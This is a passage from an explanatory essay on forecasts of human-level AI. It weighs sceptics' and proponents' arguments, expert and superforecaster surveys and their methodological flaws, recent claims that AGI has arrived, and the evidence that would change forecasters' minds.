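Sarma and colleagues, who reviewed forecasting methods for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, partly agree with Fisher and Severini. They think different definitions cause some of the disagreement, but that people with similar training in the same organisation still reach very different conclusions from the same data. In one forecasting tournament, skilled forecasters and specialists still disagreed about the risks of AI after months of structured discussion.

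But the disputes that Sarma and colleagues consider most important are largely practical. They concern whether present methods can keep improving, how quickly society will adopt the results, and how fast machines will improve once they help with AI research. People can measure all of these as they happen. Even the dispute between Lifland and Erdil is partly empirical, because researchers can compare benchmark scores with the work that AI systems do inside companies, as Naam has tried to do. Fisher and Severini have a stronger case about forecasts for the distant future, which nobody can check yet.

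### What each sceptic denies

Landgrebe and Smith deny that anyone can build a human-level machine. John Searle accepted that the brain is a machine, and he thought an artificial system could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He denied only that running a program would be enough for it to think. Fisher and Severini nevertheless place him with those who think intelligence must be biological.

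Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, denies that language models will reach human level. He thinks text teaches them too little about the physical world, and he has started a company to develop systems that learn how that world behaves. He has often said that machines will one day surpass people, but he doubts the predicted dates. JLW Newsletter's *AGI Forecasting* quotes him as telling *Time* that "it almost always takes longer" than predicted. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also rejects language models as a complete solution. He wants to combine neural networks with programs that reason by explicit rules.

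If LeCun and Marcus are right, the companies may be spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the wrong method. That would be a good reason to expect human-level machines later, but not to think they will never be built.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He considered the remaining problems difficult but solvable. Erdil has argued that it will take several decades, although he and two others wrote the Mechanize essay that calls full automation inevitable. He is a sceptic about the date and a proponent of inevitability, and the two positions are compatible.

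Acemoglu limited his analysis of AI's effects to ten years because he distrusts longer forecasts, and he expects modest effects even within that period. He argues that in work such as management, where a good result is hard to define, AI systems have to learn by copying people and so won't do better than them. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis wouldn't refute this, because a computer can check a proof. But a machine that managed a factory only as well as a typical manager would still match human performance, so his argument counts more against very large economic gains than against human-level machines.

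The best-known people who expect AGI soon include Amodei, several leaders of OpenAI, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on *AI 2027*. Most of them acknowledge that they could be wrong. Amodei wrote in 2024 that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In November 2026, Zvi wrote in *AI #195* that if trends continue and nobody slows down, AI systems capable of all remote work might or might not arrive within a year.

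### Forecasts of whether and when

Most survey researchers ask only when human-level machines will arrive, but in April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute also asked whether they will. It questioned its panel of AI experts, along with "superforecasters", who have excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. It defined AGI strictly, as a system on the market that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as human labour.

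The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Experts who assumed this would happen gave a median year of 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance, with a median year of 2047.

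To find the overall chance by a given year, we multiply the conditional chance by 80 per cent. Multiplying two medians is only a rough way to combine many people's answers, but it shows how much the condition matters.

| By the end of | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

On these figures, the overall chance reaches 50 per cent in about 2057. A newspaper report that "experts expect AGI by 2050" would leave out the one-in-five chance that the panel does not agree this century. That 20 per cent includes the possibility that the machine never arrives, but also that it might arrive later, such as in 2120, or that the panel might still disagree about whether it has arrived.

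By contrast, Live Science's *AGI could now arrive as early as 2026* described AGI as "a matter of when, not if", based on an analysis of about 8,600 predictions. Predicted dates can't show that AGI is inevitable, because someone who gives a year by which she sees a 50 per cent chance of AGI may assign some of the other 50 per cent to its never arriving.

Respondents to the 2012–13 survey *Future progress in artificial intelligence* were told to assume that science would continue without serious disruption. Even so, 16.5 per cent said that the chance of human-level machines would never reach 90 per cent, though only 4.1 per cent said that it would never reach 50 per cent.

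### Dates that keep moving closer

AI Impacts has asked researchers four times for the year by which machines will have a 50 per cent chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Portfolio reports that the answer was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 at the end of 2024, so the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. According to Sarma and colleagues, the median date for AGI on the forecasting website Metaculus moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, although Metaculus uses a definition that is easier to meet.

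People sometimes joke that AGI is always 20 years away, and Sarma and colleagues mention limited evidence that forecasters tend to place it 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they are asked. But the researchers surveyed by AI Impacts have not simply kept predicting the same wait. The latest figure falls within that range, but the 2016 figure was far outside it.

Sarma and colleagues think the shift towards shorter timelines is more convincing because surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power all show it. But the forecasters read the same news and often one another's work, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The careers charity 80,000 Hours also found, in its review *Shrinking AGI timelines*, that every group it examined had shortened its estimates, but it considers none of the forecasts especially reliable.

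A long run of revisions in one direction is also a bad sign. If a forecaster expects her next estimate to be earlier than this one, she should move this one now. Researchers have brought the date forward in every round, so either their early estimates were too late or they have recently overreacted to impressive products.

### Who answers, and what they assume

For its latest survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues, and 2,052 replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. This could make the results too cautious, since people inside the companies tend to expect faster progress. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They found that academics were more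 sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth, though both groups agreed that AI systems could come to improve themselves. Company researchers may know more, or they may be more invested in the outcome, and the interviews can't show which.

People who reject the whole subject may also refuse to answer surveys about it. Hubert Dreyfus told Müller and Bostrom that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". They then pressed 28 other people who had not replied, and three answered. On the whole, these three did not expect human-level machines later than the other respondents did, but three people are far too few to rule out a bias.

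Wording can change answers more than the choice of respondents does. In 2023 researchers expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047 but every occupation only by 2116, a gap of 69 years. A year earlier, the gap was about 104 years. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025) describes an even larger effect in an earlier survey about human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 5 per cent when respondents answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower, when they answered in the form "1 in X" and were given examples such as the chance of a lightning strike.

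The Forecasting Research Institute also misreported an early survey of its own panel. It had asked people to predict which scenario the panel would later choose, but first reported their answers as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves. It corrected the report after critics objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The two probabilities can differ widely. If every member thinks a slow scenario is 60 per cent likely and a fast one 40 per cent, and expects most of the others to pick the more likely scenario, they may all put the chance of a majority for "slow" at 95 per cent. The 2026 question about AGI also asks what the panel will agree on, but its published summary makes this clear.

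Even specialists confuse the definitions of high-level machine intelligence. Sarma and colleagues define it in one place by the "every task" standard and in another by Müller and Bostrom's "most professions" standard, which is much easier to meet and which they wrongly attribute to AI Impacts. Language models drafted most of their report and people checked it, so either could have made the mistake.

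The surveys still have some value. Panellists seem to take the work seriously, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that they spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three questionnaires. But the surveys are more reliable as evidence of what researchers believe than of when human-level machine intelligence will arrive.

### Has it already arrived?

Some people think human-level machine intelligence already exists. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, then head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". Greg Brockman of OpenAI said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man defined AGI or named a test that Astra had passed.

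Proponents' strongest evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, a test that places an AI system in unfamiliar interactive environments without written instructions. The system has to discover the goal, work out how each environment behaves and plan what to do. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the test's standard software and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The lower score is better for comparing Astra with its rivals, because all of them can use the standard software, while the higher one shows what Astra can do under better conditions.

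ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. Even a perfect score shows only that a system can master this kind of environment, and the work of an office manager or a lawyer involves much more. Expansión reported in September that Marcus disputed that Astra was AGI. He has long complained that language models are unreliable and fail unexpectedly when a problem differs from their training data.

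Other tests give lower scores. Sarma and colleagues describe one that divides human thinking into ten areas, including reasoning and memory, and compares AI systems with a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57, with long-term memory among the weakest areas. Astra is a newer, stronger model, so we can't infer its score from these figures.

In *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, Bauschard (2026) interprets Brockman's announcement of an "AGI era" as a historical judgement rather than a measurement. The first smartphone could not do most of what phones do now, but we can still date the smartphone era from it. Bauschard calls Astra "proto-AGI". Musser (2026) writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term was once confined to technical papers and that its meaning has since shifted.

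In November Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI, tried a newer system, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he defines AGI as an AI that can match most human experts at most of the intellectual work people do on a computer. He told Fable to start a business. It considered 22 ideas and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues of a newsletter for equipment sellers. It also turned a small keyboard into a games console, although he knew of no public instructions for this. Mollick concludes that Fable is "almost" AGI, or "jagged" AGI, because it still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks.

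His definition excludes most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. Suppose a job consists of 100 equally common tasks, and a system is better than any expert at 80 of them but fails at the other 20. The system can do most of the work but less than nearly all of it, so the employer still needs a person. The average score would hide this. In the post where he celebrates the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Zvi reports that AI systems are still remarkably bad at writing. In *AI #197*, he finds that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways.

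On 22 November Elon Musk announced that "undeniable superintelligence has arrived", without saying which system he meant. LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He added that robots can't do what an untrained eight-year-old can. His examples are mostly physical, so they count against superintelligence in the widest sense but not directly against a machine that does intellectual work. They do suggest that people still learn some things from much less experience than machines need.

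AGI in Mollick's sense may exist within a year or two, if it doesn't already. Nobody has shown that any system can do nearly all the intellectual work that humans can.

### Who has to prove what

Fisher and Severini think that proponents face a heavy burden of proof. They argue that anyone who believes AGI is on the horizon must also believe that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that the past is a good guide to the distant future, and that technology will keep advancing exponentially. A proponent can be certain of the conclusion only if she is certain of all three. If she gives each a 90 per cent chance and they are independent, the probability that all three hold is 73 per cent.

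How much evidence a proponent needs depends on what she claims. If she says only that somebody will probably build a human-level machine some day, she doesn't need exponential growth, because steady progress might get there too. The machine could also exist without anyone recognising it. She needs much more evidence to say that it will come within five years, and still more to say that it is certain to come.

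Sceptics who say that human-level machine intelligence will never be built also have to prove their claim by showing that some obstacle is permanent, and attempts to do so have not succeeded. The claim that nobody can know whether it will be built is easier to defend, but it doesn't justify acting as though it won't be, just as being unable to predict a fire doesn't justify cancelling home insurance.

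The standard can be much lower for practical purposes. Sarma and colleagues point out that military planners prepare for plausible dangers without first agreeing on how probable they are. For a government, spending £1 million now to avoid £20 million in losses if human-level machines arrive by 2035 would be worthwhile at any probability of arrival above 5 per cent. An official could approve the spending while believing that the machines would probably not arrive by then.

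### What would change their minds

LeCun's reply to Musk suggests what would impress him: a car that drives itself anywhere and a robot as capable as a child. Marcus has been more explicit. In 2022 he offered Musk a bet on five things that he thought AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- Watch a film and say accurately what is going on.
- Read a novel and reliably answer questions about it.
- Work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.
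- Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from ordinary instructions.
- Turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus said he would lose if AI managed three of the tasks. The work on the Riemann hypothesis suggests that AI systems are close to managing the last one, while the kitchen task still looks difficult. Marcus set a number and a deadline in advance, which made it much harder to change the criteria later.

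Sarma and colleagues propose two signs that would require people to revise forecasts of a long wait. One is an AI system that completes several-week software projects without help, and the other is AI doing more than half of AI research. If systems can now do a week's work and that length doubles every 3.6 months, they will reach a month's work in less than eight months. Erdil could reply that such measurements exaggerate what the systems do in practice, so it would help to agree beforehand on which projects count. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar by asking 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters what they would expect to happen next if AI systems achieved various hypothetical results.

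One forecast in the institute's 2026 survey can be checked well before 2050. The median expert thought it would take until 2030 for an AI system to succeed 80 per cent of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours. Superforecasters said 2028 and the public 2037. While the survey was still open, METR reported that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached that success rate on tasks that take a person three hours and six minutes. Even if that length doubled only once a year, it would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027.

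People may not change their minds even then. The institute twice asked 264 experts and superforecasters, nine months apart, to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale. Although AI systems improved a great deal in between, 74 per cent changed their rating by no more than one point. Of the rest, 15 per cent of the total raised it by more than one point and 11 per cent lowered it by more than one point.

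It is harder to find proponents who have said what would make them give up their view. Those who give dates have at least provided a test, as Vinge did when he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived after 2030. A strong sceptic such as Acemoglu might reasonably ask for a long record of accurate AI forecasts before trusting one about the 2040s. Sarma and colleagues say no such record exists yet, because too few forecasts have reached their deadlines.
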